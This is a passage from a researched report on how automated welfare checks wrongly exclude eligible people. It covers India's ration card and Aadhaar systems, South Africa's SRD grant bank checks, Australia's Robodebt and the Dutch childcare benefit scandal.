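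A presentation by the Telangana Food and Civil Supplies Department (2026) describes the procedure as of April 2026. An inspector investigates each new application in the field and uploads a signed report, which two higher-ranking officials review. The department still uses what it calls a "360° application", a name that ASEEM and others have used for Samagra Vedika. It runs death records from local authorities through this software, and has deleted 538,550 people from ration cards as a result. Anyone deleted by mistake can get back on the card by proving their identity with Aadhaar on the machine at a ration shop.

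### Haryana's living dead

That last safeguard addresses a problem that became notorious in the northern state of Haryana. The state's family identity database, Parivar Pehchan Patra, combines each family's details for use across welfare schemes. According to The Reporters' Collective, the database listed thousands of living people as dead, and the state stopped their pensions. Shrivastava, who worked on the story, adds that the stopped pensions included old-age and widows' pensions, and that people then had to go through the bureaucracy to prove they were alive.

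A false death record is easier to disprove than a false record of car ownership. A pensioner can refute it by going to an office, whereas Bismillah Bee had to find a stranger's vehicle registration. The pension still stops in the meantime. A letter or visit before the cut-off date would have reached the pensioners who were alive, though an agency might see no point in writing to someone it has recorded as dead. Telangana's remedy at the ration shop is quick, but it also comes after the deletion and works only for people whose fingerprint or iris the machine recognises.

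Several other states have built similar systems. Amnesty International lists Tamil Nadu's Makkal ID, Karnataka's Kutumba and Jammu and Kashmir's Family ID. A summit report from MoSPI, the central statistics ministry, urges states to harmonise their datasets and identify beneficiaries automatically.

### Where investigators found real ineligibility

Ineligible people do receive benefits in India. The clearest evidence from Telangana comes from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of Direct Benefit Transfer Scheme 'Aasara Pensions in Telangana'*. Auditors surveyed 480 people drawing a state pension, and 32 of them, or 7%, were ineligible by their own account. The true share could be higher, since some people would not tell an auditor they were ineligible.

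An ineligibility rate of 7% would justify checking, but it also limits how well checking can work. On a list of 1,000,000 households with that rate, software that caught all 70,000 ineligible households and falsely matched just 2% of the other 930,000 would remove 18,600 eligible households, or 21% of all removals. This share rises as the number of ineligible households on the list falls, so a system that did well in its first year would make a higher proportion of mistakes in its second.

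Duplicate and fictitious cards were a bigger problem than car owners in some places. A study for the central government, reported in the 2015 parliamentary answer, compared the number of cards in six states with the number of families implied by the census. It estimated about 16.5 million excess cards in five of the states, including 9.8 million in Uttar Pradesh and 3.4 million in Bihar, and found none in Assam. In Hyderabad, a door-to-door survey led officials to deactivate 63,932 cards and remove nearly 230,000 names, according to The Hindu, although the officials said linking cards to Aadhaar had also helped.

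The number of deletions is a poor measure of fraud. In a written answer to parliament's upper house, *Fake Ration Card Holders in the Country* (Rajya Sabha, 2022), the government reported that states had deleted 42.8 million "bogus" cards between 2014 and 2021, including 1,873,325 in Telangana. Uttar Pradesh deleted 17.1 million, far more than the study's estimate of its excess cards. Many of the cards beyond that estimate may have belonged to real families who had moved, died or become better off, and the total would include any that officials had cancelled by mistake.

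### Tax and employment records

In 2026 Delhi cancelled about 180,000 ration cards, mostly on the basis of tax data. That is more than half the 323,047 it reported deleting from 2014 to 2021. National checks now also compare ration cards with tax and employment records.

These checks can avoid confusing people like Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali if software matches records by Aadhaar number instead of name, which is possible when both records include the number. States had added Aadhaar numbers to about 86% of ration cards by early 2019, and the finance ministry's survey describes adding them to the income tax database too. Matches can still be wrong if a clerk mistyped the number or entered it on the wrong card. Masood's lawyer told the Supreme Court that some Telangana families had lost their rations because of wrong Aadhaar entries.

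Even a record matched to the right person can be out of date. If a rule excludes families with a regular job, an old employment record may still count against a worker who was laid off last year. Filing a tax return or having tax deducted also does not always mean that a household's income is above the limit.

Nobody publishes a national count of these mistakes. States cancelled nearly 25 million ration cards in five years, according to The Wire's *Nearly 2.5 Crore Ration Cards Cancelled in Last 5 Years*, and gave reasons including duplication, ineligibility, death, migration and mismatches in identity checks. The central government has advised states to verify cases properly, including through field checks, but told the Lok Sabha that identifying ineligible cards is the states' responsibility. The government's think tank, NITI Aayog (2025), has asked what would happen if just 5% of the records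 in India's digital systems were flawed and belonged to the most vulnerable citizens. India had about 203 million active ration cards in December 2025, and 5% of those would be about 10 million.

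## How do identity checks and unused cards remove eligible people in India?

Telangana's software checked whether a household had a car or a job that disqualified it. Two other checks can stop a family's grain without any evidence about its income. One uses a fingerprint match as proof that a cardholder is a real person, and the other uses regular collection of grain as a sign of need. People with worn fingerprints or a long illness can fail either check even though the law still entitles them to the food.

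### How the checks work

Household members must first link their Aadhaar numbers to the household's ration card. When someone collects grain, the shopkeeper enters the card number into a machine, which compares the person's fingerprint with the Aadhaar database. This check is called authentication, and one member who passes it can collect grain for everyone on the card. Every member must also pass a less frequent check called e-KYC.

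The Department of Food & Public Distribution's *Nationwide implementation of e-KYC procedure for beneficiaries towards ensuring 100% compliance* (2024) describes the identity check for ration beneficiaries. After a fingerprint or iris match at a ration shop, the Aadhaar database returns the person's name, address, date of birth, sex and photograph. An official compares these with the ration records and approves a close match. If the details differ, or the biometric match keeps failing, officials are supposed to check in person. They should also visit people who never came to the shop. Shopkeepers must not deny grain to a genuine beneficiary because of a biometric failure.

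Authentication and e-KYC failures affect different households. Suppose each person independently has a 2% chance of failing each check. A family of five can nearly always collect its grain, because only one member needs to authenticate, but a widow who lives alone has nobody to collect for her if her fingerprint fails. The family still has a 9.6% chance that at least one member fails e-KYC, which puts that person's share at risk.

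### Ways for an eligible person to fail

| Circumstance | What happens |
|---|---|
| Age or manual work has worn down the fingerprints | Purchases and e-KYC both fail |
| The Aadhaar number is missing or linked to the wrong card | The person may not appear on the shop's list |
| The shop has no signal | No purchase, unless the machine works offline |
| The family is working in another state | No purchases at home, and e-KYC depends on the two states' systems exchanging data |
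| The cardholder is ill and has nobody to send | No purchases and no e-KYC |

A parliamentary committee found that biometric checks failed for some elderly people and manual labourers, and that network connections were poor, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). It also noted that states had linked 99.3% of beneficiaries to Aadhaar numbers. Among about 800 million beneficiaries, the unlinked 0.7% would be about 5.6 million people.

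People who link their identity number to a ration card can still lose food if the link is wrong. The People's Archive of Rural India reports that Pathan Mahammad Ali Khan, a vegetable seller in Andhra Pradesh, linked his number soon after the state made this compulsory. His name then disappeared from his family's card, and his photograph appeared on a card in a city more than 250 kilometres away. The ration shop's machine listed four family members instead of five. Shopkeepers gave out grain for each name listed, so the family lost his share.

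The 2024 procedure partly helps migrants by letting people complete e-KYC at a ration shop in any state. When the department announced it, though, ten states, including Jharkhand and Uttar Pradesh, used their own software and still had to build the connection this required. The department also suggested telling people by text message whether officials had approved their e-KYC, but in a 2023 letter to Jharkhand it had noted that the central database held updated mobile numbers for only 9% of beneficiaries.

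### The Jharkhand experiment

The best evidence on these checks comes from the eastern state of Jharkhand. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the state's move to biometric checks using a randomised experiment and a comparison of areas before and after a later reform. It found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

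According to the study's 2020 working paper, the researchers and the state randomly chose which of 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, would introduce compulsory authentication first. The 87 early sub-districts were the treatment group, and the other 45 were the control group. The researchers then measured leakage, the gap between the grain the government sent to ration shops and the grain households said they had received.

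Authentication alone did not reduce leakage. It made collecting grain slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand received 10% less. Because a fingerprint shows only that a customer came to the shop, a dishonest dealer could still record a full sale, give the customer less grain and sell the rest. The government was still sending the shops as much grain as before.

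In July 2017, the state began adjusting its deliveries to the sales recorded on the machines. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 kilograms a month and records sales of 800. After five months, it should have 1,000 kilograms in stock according to the records, so the state could send nothing the next month. If the dealer has been selling the missing grain illegally, the storeroom is empty and customers go without. The same happens if the dealer gave the grain to people whose fingerprints had failed and never recorded those sales.

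Leakage fell sharply under this policy, but households also received less. Roughly a fifth to a third of the reduction in deliveries came out of their rations. This estimate is less certain than the one for authentication alone, because the state did not randomise the timing of the second reform. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to how the state managed the transition. The state made dealers account for grain that had gone missing in earlier months, when it could have started with a clean record.

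Jharkhand was also deleting ration cards during this period, partly because they had no Aadhaar number attached. The researchers traced a sample of deleted cards and found that nearly nine in ten belonged to real households, so few were "ghosts", cards in the names of people who did not exist. Nine in ten is not the rate of wrongful exclusion, because some of those households may have moved, held a second card or become too well-off to qualify.

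### What field surveys add

Scroll reported that cardholders in Ranchi, Jharkhand's capital district, received only 49% of their grain entitlement after the state made authentication compulsory there. The figure comes from development economist Jean Drèze's analysis of government data. Most poor households are entitled to five kilograms of grain a month for each person. The 49% figure does not show how much of the shortfall existed before the machines arrived. Authentication alone is unlikely to explain a loss that large, since the experiment found little change for the average household.

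Drèze and three co-authors then surveyed households for *Aadhaar and Food Security in Jharkhand* (2017). They found serious exclusion, especially among widows and elderly people, and no reduction in the practice of giving customers less grain than the records showed. The experiment supports both findings. A randomised trial is better than a household survey at separating the effect of the machines from other differences between villages. But an average across 15 million people can hide severe losses in small groups, and the survey helped identify those groups.

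Biometric checks don't have to exclude people on this scale. Muralidharan and his co-authors had earlier run a large experiment in Andhra Pradesh, where the state used biometric smartcards to pay pensions and wages from the rural jobs programme. Leakage fell, and the researchers found no sign that eligible people lost out. Officials could still pay people who had no card, whereas Jharkhand made authentication a condition of receiving grain. In a review that covers both states, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar list safeguards first among five policy suggestions.

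### Counting deleted cards as savings

States removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025, and the parliamentary committee said this improved the targeting of the subsidy. A 2025 assessment by the BlueKraft Digital Foundation, which the government publicised, estimated that paying benefits directly and checking identities had saved a total of 3.48 trillion rupees, more than half of it in food subsidies.

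Deleting a card saves public money only if the government was supplying grain for it and doesn't give the place to somebody else. The government repeated in a Lok Sabha answer about e-KYC that deletions make room for needy families. But states had not filled every place by July 2026, when the committee found that another 7.9 million people could be added under the legal limit on coverage.

Anyone estimating savings also has to separate fictitious people from real ones, because the treasury saves the same amount when a state deletes a fictitious person as when it deletes a widow who can't give a fingerprint. In Jharkhand, most of the deleted cards did not belong to fictitious people.

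In the same answer, the government said that e-KYC "does not lead to any marginalization" and excludes only ineligible people. But it separately told the Lok Sabha that the food department had no data on ration cards cancelled because of e-KYC. Without that count, or field checks on a sample of cancelled cards, the department cannot know whether the claim is true.

### The cards disabled in October 2026

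An order of 22 July 2025 requires states to temporarily disable any ration card that nobody has used for six months, then carry out a field check and e-KYC within three months, according to SCC Online's *Mandatory e-KYC for Ration cards every 5 Years* (2025). Every eligible household must also repeat e-KYC every five years. The order allows a few exceptions for vulnerable groups, with documented justification. State governments make the decision to freeze cards, Onmanorama (2025) noted.

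In September 2026 the central government announced that 15.8 million inactive ration cards, nearly 8% of the total, would stop working from October. Cardholders would have three months to reactivate them through e-KYC (Hindustan Times, *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October*, 2026). The parliamentary committee had listed 22 million inactive cards in July, along with 3 million duplicate beneficiaries and 3.4 million who had died.

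The government has a reasonable case for checking unused cards. A family that has collected nothing for six months loses no food on the day its card is frozen, and dealers may be diverting grain meant for such cards. Figures from the southern state of Kerala suggest that many inactive cardholders are not poor. Shihabuddin Kalikavu (2026) reported in the newspaper Mathrubhumi that about 600,000 cards there faced a freeze. Namitha Mohanan reported in Metro Vaartha that the first group affected included only 44,279 priority cards, which go to poorer households. If the two counts are comparable, priority cards made up about 7% of the total.

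But 5,370 of those 44,279 were yellow cards, which Kerala gives to its poorest households. These households are the least likely to leave free grain uncollected because they don't want it.

A six-month rule protects people whose fingerprints fail occasionally, but not a labourer whose fingerprints never work. Someone with an independent 10% chance of failing each month has a one-in-a-million chance of failing six months in a row. West Bengal's rules are stricter and allow the state to deactivate a card after two consecutive months without a collection, according to the state government. Under that rule, the same person would have a 1% chance of failing in both months of any given pair.

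Reactivating a card can also require passing the check that caused the problem. If a woman stopped collecting grain because the machine rejected her fingerprints, she may have to give the same fingerprints to get her card back. A field visit would solve this only if an official comes in time and has the authority to approve her without a match. Because the state disables the card before it investigates, she stays excluded if no one acts.

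The 2025 order gives people with duplicate cards three months to prove their status. The department's older guidelines for suspected duplicates were more generous. They gave states 90 days to investigate, followed by a 180-day grace period. During the investigation, states could keep supplying people aged 65 or over, disabled people, and people aged 50 or over who were alone on a card.

It is too early to know how many of the 15.8 million cards belong to eligible households. The three months run until about the end of December 2026, after which households that have not completed e-KYC can permanently lose their cards, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* (2026). Kerala's food minister asked the central government in October to relax the deadline. If 10% of the cards belong to eligible households, those 1.58 million cards would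 cover around 6 million people at the national average of about four per card, though inactive cards may list fewer people.

The cards still inactive after the deadline will include those of people who were away, ill or unaware of the freeze, as well as people who have died or no longer want the grain, so counting them will not show how many cards were fake. Earlier e-KYC drives also left many people unverified. Sambad English reported that Odisha suspended rice for more than 2.05 million people who had not completed e-KYC and gave them three months to do so. The Lok Sabha's *Aadhaar Based e-KYC* (2025), a parliamentary answer from December 2025, reported that 2.07 million of Punjab's 15.17 million beneficiaries had not completed it. That is nearly 14%, about twice the 7% of Telangana pensioners whom auditors found to be ineligible.

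### Face recognition for nutrition rations

India runs a separate programme that gives packets of food to pregnant women, new mothers and young children through village childcare centres. Since July 2025, the central government has required the centres to use face recognition before handing over these take-home rations. A worker photographs the recipient with a phone app, which compares the picture with one registered earlier through Aadhaar.

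Face matching helps people whose fingerprints have worn away, but it still needs a working phone, a signal and a registered photograph that resembles the person. The recipient usually has to be there, which is difficult in the last weeks of pregnancy or just after a birth, when a relative might otherwise collect the food. The Jharkhand experiment tested fingerprints, so its results don't give an error rate for face matching. They suggest that the effect of face matching will depend heavily on whether a worker can hand over the food packet when the match fails.

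### When other schemes rely on the ration card

A family that loses its ration card can lose more than its grain, because in practice other programmes use the card to find or verify poor families. Central government rules bar its use as a document of identity or proof of residence, and the state of Gujarat repeated this in a circular covered by Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat government says ration card not an identity card* (2025).

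According to *ಸೆಪ್ಟೆಂಬರ್ 30ರೊಳಗೆ Ration Card e-KYC ಕಡ್ಡಾಯ* (Hruthin, 2026), cardholders in Karnataka had until 30 September 2026 to complete e-KYC to keep both their free rice and Gruha Lakshmi, a monthly payment to women who head households. A woman whose fingerprint check failed could therefore lose both.

One aim of the October freeze was to find people who never bought grain and had obtained ration cards mainly to get other benefits, such as the national health insurance scheme, Ayushman Bharat. But a family can have enough to eat and still be unable to afford an operation. If a state's health office accepts only active ration cards, a family that bought no grain for six months could lose its hospital cover, regardless of its medical needs.

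In October 2026, the food department asked for ration cards to be separated from the Ayushman Bharat health insurance scheme, pointing out that the cards are not a formal condition of eligibility (Hindustan Times, *Food Department seeks delinking of ration cards from Ayushman Bharat*, 2026). Separation would stop a frozen card from cancelling a family's insurance. But families who have been using the card to qualify would then lose their cover unless the scheme accepted other evidence.

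Sharing one check between schemes concentrates the harm on fewer people. Suppose three schemes each wrongly reject 2% of eligible people. If their errors are independent, 5.9% of people lose at least one benefit, but almost nobody loses all three. If the schemes share a single check, only 2% of people lose any benefit, but they lose all three. LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026) describes Aadhaar-related exclusion from pensions, rural jobs and farm payments as well as rations, so one faulty record could exclude a household from several schemes.

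The central government plans to connect these systems more closely. Its food programme for 2026 to 2031 includes an AI-driven registry of ration beneficiaries, updated in real time and linked to other ministries and schemes, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet briefing* (2026). With live links, a mistaken deletion could affect a family's other benefits within hours. A correction could spread as quickly if the other schemes restore people automatically instead of making them apply again.

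## What happens when bank or tax records stand in for income?

India's checks on fingerprints and unused ration cards ignore income. Bank and tax records show real sums of money, but they may not show whether the money was income or when the person earned it. Both matter because, under welfare law, entitlement usually depends on a person's income in a particular period. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had trouble identifying what counted as income, and Australia's Robodebt scheme had trouble establishing when people earned it.

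### How a deposit becomes income in South Africa

The SRD grant began in May 2020 as pandemic relief of R350 a month for unemployed adults. It now pays R370 (about $23) to about 8 million people (Damons 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The regulations reserve it for people with "insufficient means", defined as not receiving income or financial support, and set the threshold at R624 per person per month. They do not define "income" or "financial support".

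To check an applicant's means, Sassa, the agency that runs the grant, may use a declaration, a questionnaire and what the regulations call a proxy means test. This test relies on records, unlike the formulas that score roofs and floors. Sassa looks for the applicant in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks the bank about money going into the applicant's account. The bank check counts every deposit as income, as in the earlier funeral example, and Sassa refuses the grant if a month's deposits total more than R624, according to Judge Twala (2025) in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*. If the database and bank checks disagree, Sassa goes by the bank check.

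These invented cases compare the check with the meaning of "income" that Twala later adopted, which is regular money from work, business or investments.

| What happened that month | Deposits | Income | Result of the bank check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned R400 washing clothes, as usual | R400 | R400 | Pass |
| Earned the usual R400 and borrowed R300 for medicine | R700 | R400 | Refusal |
| Earned nothing, received R650 from a brother | R650 | R0 | Refusal |
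| Earned nothing, held R5,000 for a funeral | R5,000 | R0 | Refusal |
| Earned the usual R900 at a market stall, all in cash | R0 | R900 | Pass |

The woman who borrowed R300 loses a R370 grant and still has to repay the loan. The stallholder earns more than the threshold but passes the check because the money never reached a bank.

The organisations that challenged the regulations also said that the check counts the same money twice when it moves within a household. If the person in the third row sent the brother's R650 on to a sister to buy groceries, both the person and the sister could fail. The organisations added that the check sometimes registers income when no money has arrived, and that it ignores changes in income from month to month. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Sassa repeats the check every month. One unusual deposit can therefore make an existing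 recipient lose a payment.

The databases are also out of date, and both sides in the case accepted that they were unreliable. People stay on the unemployment insurance or student aid lists after they stop receiving anything. The government argued that applicants should get their own records corrected, which Twala called absurd.

The judgment cites a 2021 report by a National Treasury team and researchers at the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit. That report estimated that these checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The estimate is based on the age of the employment data, which was more than one to two years old, and on how often South Africans move in and out of work, not on a count of actual cases. It also predates the current rules. According to allAfrica (2026), the challengers said at the 2026 appeal hearing that the database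 error was 33% and that 99% of applicants' appeals failed.

### How many people the grant turns away

The judgment gives figures for three months:

| Month | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

In April 2022, new regulations cut the threshold from R595 to R350 and made online applications compulsory. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) attributes the fall in recipients to the digital application process. The table only partly supports this explanation. Approvals halved because applications halved, while the share approved didn't change. The online form, the lower threshold or both may have discouraged people from applying, and the figures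 can't separate their effects.

The threshold rose to R624 later that year, after Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court and the government settled. By March 2023 the number of applications had mostly recovered, but the refusal rate had risen from 31% to 41%. Some of the 5.7 million refused applicants did have incomes above the threshold, so not all of these refusals were wrongful.

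A better measure of exclusion compares approvals with the government's estimate that 18.3 million people of eligible age have incomes below the threshold. Even if all 8.3 million approvals were correct, the grant missed at least 55% of these people, including everyone who never applied. Both sides also accepted that 10% to 15% of successful applicants go unpaid each month. The government said this was often because their bank or phone details were wrong.

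### What the High Court struck down

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, brought their case in 2023. The Treasury answered that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and waste, and that no method other than a bank check could prove a person's means as reliably. It said that without the check the state would in effect be paying everybody, and that appeals would deal with mistakes. The government conceded that appeals should allow new evidence. The Treasury also argued that ignoring gifts and loans, even large ones, would produce senseless results and cost up to R60 billion a year.

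Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but found these ones unreasonable and unlawful. A bank check cannot show why money arrived, and some applicants share an account with relatives or have none. Sassa's own reports had called the check a blunt instrument. On 23 January 2025 he adopted the narrower meaning of "income" and held that "financial support" covers only regular money that the person has a legal right to receive. He also declared these parts of the system invalid:

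- the requirement to apply online, with no option of applying at a Sassa office
- both the database checks and the bank check
- the ban on new evidence in appeals
- the rule that payments stop when the year's budget runs out
- the R624 threshold and the R370 payment, which the government must plan to raise because inflation has eroded both

The challengers also objected to a question on the application form about all money received in the past month, including gifts. Twala let the question stand because Sassa can ask about a gift and then leave it out of the calculation.

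He also found that the government was using the checks to limit the number of recipients. It knew that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million. This gave it a motive to exclude people, although a crude check would exclude the same people even if nobody intended it to.

The judgment describes the R60 billion figure in some places as an increase *of* R60 billion and in another as an increase *to* R60 billion. At R370 a month, R60 billion pays for 13.5 million people. Adding that many to the roughly 8 million already on the grant would exceed the number of eligible people, so an increase *to* R60 billion is more plausible. This implies that the government expected roughly 5 million more people to qualify if Sassa stopped counting gifts and loans.

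The judgment's weak point is that, with both checks gone, Sassa would have only the declaration and the questionnaire, which a dishonest applicant can get past. The challengers had proposed a fallback, under which Sassa would ignore the bank results until it satisfied the court that it had fixed the faults. Twala instead struck down the bank check outright.

### The appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The Treasury said that raising the grant and the threshold could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion, which is separate from the cost of redefining income. Counsel for Sassa acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. He argued that replacing automation with human decisions would lead to "administrative paralysis", with about 15 million people on the system.

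Jason Brickhill, for the challengers, replied that a government that needs to limit the number of recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly. This is the strongest argument against the checks. A lower income threshold would also exclude people, but the poorest would keep the grant, and voters could see what the government had chosen. A bank check that counts gifts can exclude someone who has no income but whose brother sent money for food.

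Damons reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is holding back a permanent income support policy until the court rules.

### How Robodebt spread a year's pay over every fortnight

In Australia, the problem with using tax records was timing. Many benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, which recipients report as they go. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government compared these reports with tax records to find people it had overpaid. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) explains that the system took a person's employment income from the tax office, divided it evenly over the fortnights under review, and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one, a method called income averaging.

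Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing. They earn A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that a simplified benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
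| Benefit paid, correctly | A$0 | A$600 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

The person reported truthfully every fortnight and owes nothing. But the system attributes A$1,000 of undeclared earnings to each of 13 fortnights and calculates a debt of A$5,850, three-quarters of all the benefit paid.

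Averaging can also miss a real debt. If someone on benefit earned A$2,000 in one fortnight, didn't report it and had no other pay that year, their average would be A$77 a fortnight. That is below the A$100 allowance, so the system would miss the A$600 overpayment.

Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, and people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have it. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebts use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to errors because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

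When the system found a discrepancy, it first prompted the person to explain it, and raised a debt if they didn't supply enough information. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that the reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people would have needed payslips that were several years old. The government recovered the debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

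One case suggests that Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, could have found the facts itself. After a woman named Amato went to court, Centrelink obtained records from her employers and cut her debt to A$1.48. It was later found to have underpaid her by A$480, according to PPESydney.

In 2019 the government conceded that averaging alone gave it no legal basis for a debt. Under the Federal Court's 2021 declaration, a debt was invalid only if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. Under that wording, officials can still use a mismatch with tax records as a reason to make enquiries.

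### Scale, findings and compensation

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The harm was mainly false debt, and most of the people affected had already received the benefit they were entitled to. But when the government deducted repayments from someone's current benefit, an eligible person received less than the law provided.

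The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also found that the way the scheme used averaging did not produce accurate results. The evidence before it was that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to the commissioner's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). This matters for the fraud-scoring systems covered in the next section.

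Its evidence also changed the litigation. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and was more inclined to see it as a blunder. But Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, recorded that the government had continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting averaging and despite legal advice that it was unlawful. He set aside the 2021 settlement and let the claimants add a claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The parties settled, so no court has tried that claim. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme.

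The Robodebt settlement is worth A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. It brings the scheme's total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The court's order first takes A$35 million out of the compensation for the company that funded the case, which leaves claimants about A$3,500 each on average. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the funder has appealed over its payout.

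Robodebt claimants should have their compensation by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed a law in September to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Without an exemption, a one-off payment for a false debt could have counted as income and reduced someone's benefit.

Centrelink had made a smaller version of the same mistake for much longer. When a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, Centrelink spread the wages evenly across the days in the pay period, regardless of which days the person had worked. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) puts the resulting unlawful debts at A$4.31 billion, affecting almost three million people, with a median of only A$330. Centrelink has to recalculate the debts using a court-approved method, and some people may still owe about the same amount.

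### What a correct rule would have needed to know

| | South Africa's grant | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Regular income or support below R624 a month, as the High Court read it | Earnings in each fortnight on benefit |
| Target variable | All deposits in the month | Taxable pay divided by the number of fortnights |
| Time period | Too short to show whether money is regular | Too long to show when the person earned it |
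| Default if nobody explains the record | Refusal | Debt |
| Main harm | Eligible people go without the grant | People repay money they don't owe |

Sassa assessed income over too short a period, and Robodebt over too long a one. If Sassa averaged deposits over three months, a single gift of R650 would count as R217 a month, too little to disqualify someone on its own. But the longer period would repeat Robodebt's mistake, because a person who lost a job last month would still appear to have wages. Changing the period also wouldn't show what each deposit was for.

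In South Africa, a correct decision depends on whether each large deposit was pay, a loan, a gift or somebody else's money, and whether it is likely to recur. Sassa can work out some of this from bank records. The same sum from the same employer every month is probably a wage, while a burst of small transfers from twenty people is probably something else. For the rest, Sassa would have to ask the applicant, which it could do with a question already on the form. To limit the work, it could ask only people whose deposits exceed the threshold, since the others have passed anyway.

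The Australian government needed to know only what the person had earned in each fortnight on benefit, which employers' payroll records usually show. Robodebt saved staff time by making recipients collect those records themselves. If they didn't answer, the government treated their silence as proof of a debt, even though the letter might have gone to an old address or the employer might have closed. An agency that has only an annual total can tell that there may be a discrepancy, but not whether it overpaid the person or by how much.

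## What happens when the system is built to find fraud and overpayment?

Agencies that look for fraud and overpayment usually report how much money they have saved. That total can include benefits they have stopped paying to eligible people, as with India's deleted ration cards. An agency that judges its software by savings may therefore prefer a version that excludes more eligible people.

### How a wrongful refusal becomes a saving

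Suppose a benefit is worth $2,000 a year.

| What the agency does | Added to reported savings | Money it should have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stops paying an ineligible person | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Stops paying an eligible person | $2,000 | $0 |
| Goes on paying an eligible person | $0 | $0 |
| Corrects a $500 underpayment | –$500 | $0 |

Suppose an agency counts $2,000 in savings for each person its software removes, and is choosing between two versions. The first removes 900 ineligible people and 100 eligible ones, for a reported saving of $2 million. The second removes 950 ineligible people and 650 eligible ones, for $3.2 million. The second looks 60% better, but 550 of the 600 extra people it removes are eligible. If the agency subtracted $2,000 for each eligible person removed instead of adding it, the first version would score $1.6 million and the second $0.6 million.

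Few agencies could do this subtraction, because they don't know which removals were wrong. Payment records show the savings, but an agency learns of a wrongful refusal only if the person appeals or someone reinvestigates the case. Telangana also claimed savings from Samagra Vedika without a count of wrongful removals to subtract.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax office pays it in advance and checks the claim later. During the 2010s, the office demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it wrongly treated as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

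The tax office used a risk model trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications by how likely they were to be incorrect, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Both an invented childminder and an honest mistake about hours could make an application incorrect.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, although foreign parents living legally in the Netherlands could also qualify for the allowance. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

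An application with a high score went to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International's 2021 study of the scandal found that the official received no explanation of the score, and so didn't know what might be wrong.

A separate rule determined the size of the debt. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and if they could not prove they had paid all of their share, the tax office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €8,000, and a parent could prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed €8,000. If the allowance had instead covered 80% of the €9,500 in proven costs, the parent would have owed €400.

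The model affected which families the tax office checked, and the recovery rule turned small discrepancies into ruinous debts. The parent in this example would have owed €8,000 even if the model had made no mistakes. Removing nationality from the model would have changed who faced that risk, but not the size of the debt. The tax office also found many of its targets without the model. In the best-known case, investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents who used it.

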